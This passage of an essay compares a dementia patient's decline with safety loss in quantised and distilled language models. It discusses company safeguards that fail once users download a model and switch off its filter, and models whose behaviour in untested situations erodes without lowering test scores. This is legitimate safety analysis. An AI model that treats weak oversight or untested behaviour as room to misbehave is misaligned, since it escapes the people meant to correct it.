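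Society also treats patients and models differently. As a patient declines, her family may take over her bank account, hide the car keys and check the label before she brings her husband his tablets. People compress models, by contrast, to use them more widely. Kadadekar describes quantisation as part of the default way to run language models locally or on a tight budget. With wide use, even a small moral failing can do a great deal of harm. If a compressed model handled ten million requests a day and gave a dangerous answer to one in 100,000, it would give 100 dangerous answers a day.

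A company can filter a model's answers, require a person to approve risky actions, or withdraw a version that behaves badly. These precautions are probably the closest equivalent to a spouse who reads labels for a person with dementia. They are much weaker once people have downloaded the model to their own computers, because anybody can switch off the filter and the company cannot take back the copies.

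Finally, distillation can be repeated, because engineers can distil a student from a teacher that was itself a student, whereas a patient goes through the disease only once. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which evaluated 32 models, concluded that distillation and other training done after a model's initial training may systematically weaken its safety. Such losses could add up over a chain of students.

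Christiano's answer to this worry was that correction can repair the losses, and a simple calculation shows how much that could help. Let *g* be the share of the original good will that remains. Suppose each round of distillation keeps a fraction *r* of it, and retraining then restores a fraction *c* of whatever is missing. After one more round,

new *g* = *rg* + *c*(1 − *rg*)

and over many rounds *g* settles at

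*c* ÷ [1 − *r*(1 − *c*)]

With *r* = 0.99 and *c* = 0.1, that is about 0.92. Without any correction, the loss would continue from round to round.

Even modest repairs can stop the decline if engineers can find what needs repairing. Suppose a fifth of a model's good will concerns situations that no test covers, such as a confused old man asking it the same question again and again. Correction would preserve most of the other four-fifths, but the untested fifth would keep shrinking without affecting the test scores.
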